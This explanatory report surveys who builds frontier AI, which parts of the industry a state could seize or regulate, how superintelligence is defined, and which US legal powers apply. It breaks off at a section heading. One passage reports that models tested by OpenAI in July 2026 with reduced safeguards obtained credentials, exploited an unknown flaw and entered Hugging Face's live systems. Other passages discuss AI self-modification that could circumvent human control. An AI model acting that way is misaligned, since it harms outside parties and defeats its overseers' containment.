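# Artificial Superintelligence and State Control: Who Would Hold It Before and After It Arrives

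## Who builds advanced AI and what a state could take hold of

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds both individuals and organisations at nearly all intellectual work. No developer has announced that it has built ASI, and researchers disagree about what would count, but several large companies are openly working towards it. Governments already regulate these companies, buy from them and occasionally block their products. How much further governments would go, before and after ASI is built, depends partly on who has the technology and which parts of it a state could take control of.

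A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs a very large number of specialised chips in a data centre for months, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. Customers of the leading American companies normally don't see the weights. They send requests over the internet to a service that the developer operates.

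### Who builds frontier models

A small number of firms in the United States and China build advanced AI. On the American side, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, list Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). They put American and Chinese control of frontier computing power at about 90%, and they estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. For nearly every other government, then, frontier AI is foreign-owned.

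No American company is far ahead of the rest. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the index, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again placed the two companies at the top. A government that seized one of these firms would own only one of several near-equal competitors.

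Chinese developers are some months behind the frontier. The State of AI Report names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI among the closest. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, and Chinese companies now lead in models of this kind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap depends on the test. Barry reports a longer lag for hacking and defence in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot study beforehand.

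A joint British and American government assessment in July 2026 illustrates what a gap of a few months means in practice. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. On a harder test of 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare raw ability. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but it could still complete an intrusion that no public model could have completed a year or two earlier.

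### What a state could take hold of

Data centres are the easiest part of this industry to find because they are huge and expensive and draw power on the scale of a city. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that a record training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of chips comparable to the H100, Nvidia's leading product when the paper was written. The supply chain for these chips is also very narrow. By Belfield's count, many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the goods that the world's nuclear exporters jointly restrict has between 6 and 59. A government can inspect a data centre, cut its power or stop chips from reaching it. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips at random, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

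Single chips are much harder to track. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Belfield also concedes that controlling AI through chips would be much less useful if better methods required far fewer of them, or if developers learned to spread one training run across many scattered sites.

Weights, by contrast, are a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and at one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original untouched, so the owner may not notice a theft, and border inspections can't catch a file sent over a network. Guarding weights is possible but difficult. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for them, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which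 would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a leading intelligence service takes the fourth or fifth. Companies may have improved in the two years since, but they were well short of those levels. Once an open-weight model is published, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who steals or downloads a model still needs chips to run it at scale, which is one reason chips and weights matter together.

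Research methods are harder still to see. A method may be a better way to arrange the network, prepare the data or reward good answers, and an engineer can often explain the main idea in a conversation. Companies treat methods as their most sensitive property. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the pace of research inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic removed from the published text most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A government can classify methods, as it does weapon designs, but it cannot take an idea back from a rival who has already heard it or worked it out alone. The closeness of the leading companies suggests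 that one or the other happens often.

The staff hold much of this knowledge. A state can identify the leading researchers, screen them, forbid them to work for foreign competitors and limit what the foreign nationals among them can access. But staff can resign, emigrate or work badly, and an order does little to prevent bad work. A government that took a company's buildings but lost its researchers would have the world's best model for perhaps a few months.

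A state can most quickly control the service through which customers reach a model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it shut both models down worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice. This form of control is limited, because a shutdown leaves the weights in place and the developer's own staff can go on using the model. While the service is running, a competitor can also copy some of the model's capability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them, a practice known as distillation.

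### How fast capability is moving

A government's choice among these points of control would matter less if AI changed slowly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is changing, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

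In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little more than tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

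A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. It also does not mean that the model can replace an employee for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

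Outside checks support the trend more than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Applied to a horizon of 27 hours, that margin gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

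Models look less capable on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure at 80% reliability with what OpenAI and Google found in their own internal use. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. When Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, Hong found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is very fast where a computer can check the answer, but slower and harder to measure where success takes judgement.

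### Intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage

One idea that connects this speed to state power is the intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. Better models speed up the research, which produces still better models, and each cycle involves less waiting for human researchers.

The first half of the loop seems to have started. METR's investigators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They saw no obvious bottleneck to its growing over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, and rests largely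 on tasks with clear answers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from more chips and better methods. If each has supplied half of it, and the supply of chips grows only as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model that weights these two equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so finding methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

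Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year. This estimate deserves attention but also a good deal of caution, because it starts from one company's internal index, and at the low end of METR's range there is hardly any acceleration to compound. The compounding may also slow, because experiments will still need chips, good ideas will keep getting harder to find, and models are still poor at choosing what to study. But if AI systems do take over the research, a state would gain less from controlling human researchers and more from controlling weights and data centres, because the researchers would in effect be software running on chips.

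A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every other actor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An ordinary technological lead rarely grows that large, because rivals catch up within a few years by copying, buying or stealing the technology. An intelligence explosion could prevent them from catching up. Closed models are now four months ahead of open-weight models. If the leader's progress suddenly became ten times faster while the follower's did not, the leader could do in four months what used to take more than three years.

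Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on factors that no benchmark measures. The follower might also speed up, or steal the weights. The leader would have to turn its software into weapons, factories or money before anyone reacted, and a nuclear-armed rival would still have its missiles. But the idea can influence officials even if they are unsure of the outcome. A government that thinks a decisive advantage is even fairly likely has a reason to want it and a stronger reason to deny it to others, and if it expects an intelligence explosion, it has little time to act.

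### Before and after arrival

Until a superintelligence exists, state control means control over people, companies and machines, which governments have long practised. Licences, court orders, contracts, export bans and soldiers at the gate of a data centre work because people understand the threat and would rather comply, or because machines stop when their power is cut.

Once a superintelligence exists, the state must also control the system itself. Controlling the company that built it helps only to the extent that the company controls the system. A small version of this problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed to be sealed. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and got into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models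 had gone rogue. They say the models did what the testers had asked, and they blame the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are probably right about these models, and if so, a government running the same test in the same environment would have had the same break-in.

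## What counts as artificial superintelligence

A government that plans to change its policy once superintelligence exists needs a way to recognize it. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have offered definitions since 1965, but the same system could easily meet one and fall far short of another.

### Good, Bostrom and the 2025 statement

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote an early definition that people still cite. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the best individual in each activity, so the machine would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at negotiation.

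Good then argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes the passage.

Good's definition is stricter than this argument requires. A machine that far surpassed people only at designing machines could start an intelligence explosion, even if it wrote poor novels and negotiated badly. Officials who waited for superhuman ability in every field might overlook it in machine design, the field that matters most.

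Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence slightly more loosely, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The words "virtually all" allow a few weak spots, and "any intellect" could cover software, an enhanced brain or a network of minds. Narrow systems don't qualify, and Bostrom gives the example of a chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else.

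Bostrom also describes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in under an hour.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
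- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the collective form is best at work that divides into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. The quality form can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. This practical limit is what matters to a government, because no person can do work that would take a million years. The limit holds even if quality is only speed, as it may be according to one objection, since a person with paper and unlimited time can follow the steps of any computation.

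Some forms of superintelligence would be easier to detect than others. One that consists of many copies of a model would need a huge number of chips, which inspectors can find. A quality superintelligence, which thinks better than humans rather than just faster or in more copies, might be no larger than an ordinary frontier model, so inspectors would learn little about it by counting chips.

Campaigners have since used the term in a political demand. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures. In the text reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would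 proceed "safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". The demand doesn't define superintelligence. An introductory paragraph, reprinted in *Statement on Superintelligence*, comes closest to defining it when it describes the companies' goal of building superintelligence that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

That is close to Bostrom's test, but "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and the second is a far higher bar. A ban on development also needs a test that works on unfinished systems. An inspector would have to judge from a training plan whether the result would be superintelligent, which even developers can't yet predict reliably.

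A stricter definition requires ASI to far exceed organisations as well as individuals. This suits the study of state control, because a government is itself a large organisation and already employs many people who are cleverer than its ministers, but it has never had a system that plans better than a whole ministry or general staff. Some people in the industry go further. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, although no scale exists for measuring such a difference.

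### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across most intellectual work. By definition, ASI differs only in degree, because it far exceeds them. The gap may be small in practice because AGI would be software. A company with one artificial researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and if enough of them worked well together, they would meet Bostrom's description of a collective superintelligence without any further discovery.

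Transformative AI is usually defined by its effect on the world rather than its abilities, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems that automated most jobs would therefore be transformative without being AGI, while a superintelligence kept in a sealed laboratory would not yet be transformative.

This definition appeals to governments because they care about effects, but it is a poor trigger for action. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, and a government that waited for proof of a comparable change would respond years too late to make a difference.

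### The legal definition in S. 2938

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have tried to write ASI into law. They introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Congress has not enacted it.

Under the bill, AI is artificial superintelligence if it has three characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. A developer therefore could not escape the definition by removing a memory tool that an engineer could put back in an afternoon.

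**Long autonomous operation.** The AI must be able to make software or a device work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives. The senators don't say how many hours this means. METR's time horizon can't be used to set the number, because it measures how long tasks take humans. Running a business for a year is closer to what the senators describe, but officials would have to decide how much less than that is enough.

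The bill's performance clause requires an AI to be able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. Because an AI need only match people in most domains, the clause describes AGI. I. J. Good's definition required a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at everything, whereas a system could satisfy this clause without surpassing people at any task. The clause also doesn't specify which humans to compare the AI with. A frontier model does much better against an average adult than against a specialist in each field, and the result also depends on how an official divides work into domains.

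**Self-modification.** The AI must "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so expose humanity to serious risks of a new kind. This is the only part of the definition that goes beyond AGI, and it requires the AI to be more dangerous, not more intelligent. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make the requirement fairly easy to meet. An AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's job could retrain a copy of itself if it had access to its weights and enough chips. Whether it counts as superintelligent may therefore depend on where a company keeps the weights. A far more intelligent system could fall outside the definition if it had no means of changing itself.

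Together, the clauses set the threshold near AGI. That is reasonable as an early warning, since a legislature that wants to prevent ASI has to act before it exists, but calling the threshold "ASI" is misleading.

The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. If ASI "seems likely to arise", the programme would have to draft options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which is an unusual requirement in American legislation. Nationalization here would mean state ownership of a company or its key assets. The clause would not give the department power to take anything over, but it would require officials to have plans ready before ASI arrived. Because the bill's threshold for ASI is so low, they could argue that this duty applied as soon as AGI looked likely.

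The bill's immediate duties apply to companies developing any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is about a month's work for 100,000 H100 chips at typical efficiency. These developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Computing power is a crude proxy for ability, but a company can know before a training run whether it will cross the threshold, whereas nobody can know in advance whether the resulting system will meet a definition of superintelligence.

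The research institute MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, liked the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators take the subject seriously, but objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The objection is largely right, but the bill also covers developers that have taken steps to begin a training run, so the Secretary of Energy could apparently request information before training starts if the Secretary knew about the planned run.

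### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after the senators introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal executive branch's name for all artificial intelligence. Technology companies signed a separate accord with the White House the same day, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

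The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. This includes spam filters, since the definition doesn't require superhuman ability. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are, and that federal law will cover the same technologies unless Congress amends it. Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence.

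The new name has spread unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) tracks the government's own pages. On 2 October, AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October it had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". A White House fact sheet even applied the new name to a policy framework from March. Other agencies use both terms. Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

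Dickey's *AI by any other name* treats this as a practical problem of managing two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. That is probably the main problem for companies. Political debate has a worse one, because people still use the old meaning of superintelligence. In the week of 30 November, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the order's vocabulary would mean banning all AI, including spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu also used the older meaning when he said that Congress would keep "SI" for frontier models near or past the high bar of superintelligence.

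If Congress wrote the order's usage into law, any later bill about ASI would need a different word for it. Even without a new law, the usage makes official announcements harder to interpret. A president could correctly say under the order that the United States has Super Intelligence without revealing anything to the public or foreign governments about what American laboratories had built.

### Three test cases

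Actual and imagined systems show how far apart the definitions are. One useful case is a system that settles famous open problems in mathematics but is weaker elsewhere, which is roughly where AI stood at the end of 2026. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, within a day. OpenAI (October 2026) published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The following month an OpenAI system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about short paths between the corners of high-dimensional shapes, and Lean accepted that proof too, as Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

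Anthropic followed on 2 December with a solution to the invariant subspace problem, the question of, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. Anthropic's model built a counterexample, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). The best mathematicians had tried for decades without achieving these results. Yet public models still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's office tests. Anthropic's result came from an internal model, which may do better.

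Now suppose that a developer has an AI equal to a capable human researcher in all intellectual work, and runs a million copies at ten times human speed. Together they would do ten million researcher-years of work each year. They would be too slow to count as Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which must be several orders of magnitude faster than humans, but they might count as a collective superintelligence. Identical copies share the same blind spots, so a million of them may discover less than a million different people would. The developer could reduce this problem by training groups of copies in different fields. The supply of chips for experiments would also limit their progress. In a simple model where the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, ten thousand times the labour gives only a hundred times the pace, though that would still be an enormous increase.

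A company with 100,000 employees can design an airliner, which no single person could do, so it exceeds every individual at a great deal of intellectual work. Bostrom would count it as a collective intelligence, but it can't be a collective superintelligence, because that would require it to far outperform every existing cognitive system, including itself.

| Definition | Settles famous mathematical problems, weaker elsewhere | A million fast copies of a human-level researcher | A large human organisation |
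|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | No | Probably, if the copies count as one machine | No, it is not a machine |
| Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense (2014) | No | Yes, if they work well together | No |
| Superintelligence in the 2025 statement | No | Probably, against individuals; unclear against all humans together | No |
| ASI in the strict sense, exceeding organisations too | No | Probably, if they work well together | No |
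| AGI | No | Yes, and one copy is enough | No |
| Transformative AI | Only if very large effects follow | Very likely, once people use the results | No |
| ASI in S. 2938 | No, unless it still matches people in most domains | Yes, and one copy may be enough | No |
| Super Intelligence in the 2026 order | Yes | Yes | No, though its spam filter is |

The mathematics system fails nearly every definition because those definitions require breadth. But a government would be unwise to ignore narrow systems for that reason, since one that was equally strong in computer intrusion or AI research could matter a great deal to national security without being superintelligent.

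Whether the copies count as a superintelligence can depend on whether officials assess them individually or together. A regulator who tested one copy would report a capable researcher, while one who assessed the whole data centre might report a superintelligence. A developer could go from the first to the second by renting more chips to run more copies, without a new training run for anyone to inspect.

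### Who certifies the threshold

There may therefore be no agreed date for the arrival of superintelligence, because people who give different dates can each be right under the definition they use. Suppose a developer finishes its human-level researcher in January and lets it work on its own training code. The system may meet the definition in S. 2938 that month. By summer the developer has enough chips to run a million copies, and some experts say the system meets Bostrom's test. Others reply that the copies coordinate badly and still plan worse than a good government department. Changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, if they come, show up in economic statistics years later.

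Whoever has the authority to settle such a dispute has real power, especially if a legal duty or a seizure depends on the answer. The United States already has a modest example. An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to develop a secret benchmark. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, will use it to decide which new models count as frontier models in a voluntary scheme, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers in the scheme can ask in advance how the agency is likely to classify a model. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists classified benchmarking among the order's measures in its entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

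Keeping the questions secret makes sense because developers who knew them could train a model to pass or to fail. But outsiders can't check a score on a test they have never seen, so a company, legislature or ally that disagreed with the agency would have little evidence to support its case.

Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill addresses part of this problem. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by a joint resolution signed into law. The bill puts no similar check on the judgement that ASI "seems likely to arise", which would lead officials to draft plans for nationalization. An administration could therefore make that judgement early if it wanted those plans, or keep putting it off if it was close to the companies.

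Developers would have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down a system's abilities. A claim of superintelligence could attract investors and customers, but it could also lead the government to intervene. Because companies test their strongest models internally before anyone else sees them, the developer's own staff would be the first who could apply any of these definitions.

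## What state control means, from inspection to monopoly

State control is a government's effective power to decide how a developer builds, secures and releases an AI system and what people may do with it. A government can have a great deal of this power without owning anything, and even a large stake in a company can give it almost none.

### Ownership and control

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Under the order, which is appended to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), shareholders kept their shares and managers stayed in their positions. The companies could still collect money in their own names and pay dividends, but their presidents became operating managers for the United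 States and had to follow the Secretary's directions. The government therefore controlled the mills during the seizure without owning them.

A government can own a stake in a company without controlling it. In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, becoming one of its largest shareholders. But it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it had very little say over what Intel produced.

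The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" often obscures important questions, such as who has custody of a model, who can release it and who makes the final decision. The essay places the formal seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum of state control. That seems right, but ownership still matters in one respect. A regulator can make only the decisions that a statute gives it, whereas an owner can make any decision that the law or a contract doesn't assign to someone else. AI changes faster than legislatures write statutes, so many important decisions may be ones that legislators didn't foresee.

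### Seven degrees of control

State control over AI can be arranged by how much it takes out of the developer's hands:

1. **Sight.** Officials know what a developer is training, how many chips it is using and what the resulting model can do.
2. **Security requirements.** The government sets rules for guarding weights, research methods and buildings, and perhaps for screening staff.
3. **Use authority.** The government decides what a model may be used for, by its own agencies or by private customers.
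4. **Release authority.** The government decides whether, when and to whom the developer makes a model available.
5. **Direction of research.** The government decides what the developer trains and studies, including what it must leave alone.
6. **Ownership.** The government holds shares in the developer, or owns the weights and data centres outright.
7. **Monopoly.** Only the government, or bodies under its orders, may build or hold the most capable systems.

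A government can skip degrees of control. In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of two Anthropic models to foreigners, when showing it unreleased models was still voluntary for developers. Intel is an example of ownership without any of the earlier degrees. But the earlier degrees support the later ones. Officials who can't see what a developer is training will have trouble directing its research, and a monopoly with poor security may end when someone copies the weights.

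### State monopoly and three things it resembles

A state monopoly on advanced AI is a rule, backed by force, that only the state or bodies under its orders may build or hold the most capable systems. Without a ban on everyone else, a government that built the world's best model would not have a monopoly, because private companies would still be free to build a better one.

The United States has created a monopoly of this kind before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government exclusive ownership of all fissionable materials, required licences for private use and made it a crime to disclose nuclear secrets, as *The Nationalization of AI Labs* (2026) recounts. The government still relied on contractors such as the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for decades.

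A commercial monopoly is a market with one seller. A developer would have one if it pulled so far ahead that nobody bought from its competitors, but a new company could still legally enter the market. The government might have no control over the monopolist, but it would have only one company to deal with, which would make a later takeover simpler.

In a sole-customer arrangement, the government is the only buyer. A shipyard that builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy is privately owned, but it has nobody else to sell them to, so the Navy largely decides what it designs and builds. This control depends on the customer's money, and frontier developers earn most of their revenue from businesses and individuals. To become their only customer, a government would have to forbid those sales or replace the revenue, and replacing it would be very expensive.

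The German sociologist Max Weber used "monopoly" in yet another sense. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Under this definition, private guards and hunters can carry guns, provided the state decides who may use force and when. Similarly, a government could let private companies own superintelligent systems and still satisfy Weber's definition, as long as it effectively decided whether anyone could use them for violence. Licences and use authority might be enough for that. So an argument that no state could tolerate a private army of AI systems supports a good deal of control, but it doesn't by itself support a state monopoly on building them.

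### The instruments between regulation and seizure

In 2024, the researchers Cheng and Katzke forecast that American state control over companies would grow step by step while the companies stayed privately owned, a process they called soft nationalization. To support this forecast, they listed thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which include options ranging from mild to severe.

The mildest form of government oversight is a feed of data on a developer's operations, and the most intrusive is a permanent official inside the company, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The government could also involve itself in management, starting with an adviser and going as far as appointing executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Limits on development range from a duty to report large training runs, through advance approval and licensing,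 to a ban. To control sales, officials could ask for a list of the developer's customers, require it to check their identities, approve large contracts in advance or become the only distributor.

Other groups cover computing power, permitted uses, staff, research secrets, cybersecurity, the containment of models, taxes and profits. The controls on staff range from security clearances and travel restrictions to compulsory government employment, which Cheng and Katzke concede would amount to conscription. The containment controls include a switch that a federal agency could use to shut down a running system. The financial options include a minority stake, a majority stake, a full buyout and a golden share, which lets its holder veto major decisions.

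The thirteen groups contain about fifty options, and only about half a dozen transfer a developer's shares, data centres, research or staff to the government. For example, a government that wants to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights can choose among clearances, audits, physical security rules and secrecy orders before it needs to buy any part of the developer.

The list is less useful for deciding when soft nationalization has begun, because it includes government contracts and incident reports, which are ordinary in many industries. Governments inspect and license banks and drug companies, but few people would call those companies partly nationalized. The term fits better once officials regularly make decisions that a company's managers would otherwise make, such as which models to train or which customers to serve.

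### American powers to see and to secure

Congress has passed no general law for controlling frontier models, so officials rely on powers it created for factories, trade, patents and sanctions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys these powers and concludes that they could not together form a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, but that several could supply parts of one.

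The best known is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Act as a collection of separate authorities, some narrow and some potentially broad. Some people mistake it for a general power to nationalize. Three parts remain in force. Title I lets the president give government orders priority, Title III lets the president finance production, and Title VII contains definitions and various powers, including one to collect information.

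Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the government's main legal means of finding out what AI developers are doing. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries, and as of 2024 it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the DPA more ambitiously, requiring developers of powerful models to report continually on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

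Lawyers disagree about how far section 705 goes. LawAI found the main public objections to Biden's reporting rule dubious, though it considered the rule unusually aggressive for peacetime. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that a president can't use the DPA to force developers to submit models for vetting before release. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company's test results are plainly information, while the model itself is a product, and a power to inspect a company's books and premises is a weak basis for demanding it. On that reading, the government can probably learn a lot about a model but can't compel the developer to hand it over.

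The government's simplest tool for imposing security requirements is a contract. A president can attach conditions to federal purchases if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement, which LawAI describes as a lenient test. An agency could therefore refuse to buy from a developer that protects its model weights poorly. A developer can avoid these conditions by giving up federal business. To partly address this, LawAI suggests forbidding contractors from dealing with companies that don't comply. LawAI thinks this novel step would probably survive in court.

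Invention secrecy orders are an older tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation, and anyone who knowingly breaks the order risks prison. This power works through patent applications, but frontier developers protect their most valuable methods as trade secrets and don't patent weights, so secrecy orders would miss most of what a government would want to protect.

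### American powers over use and release

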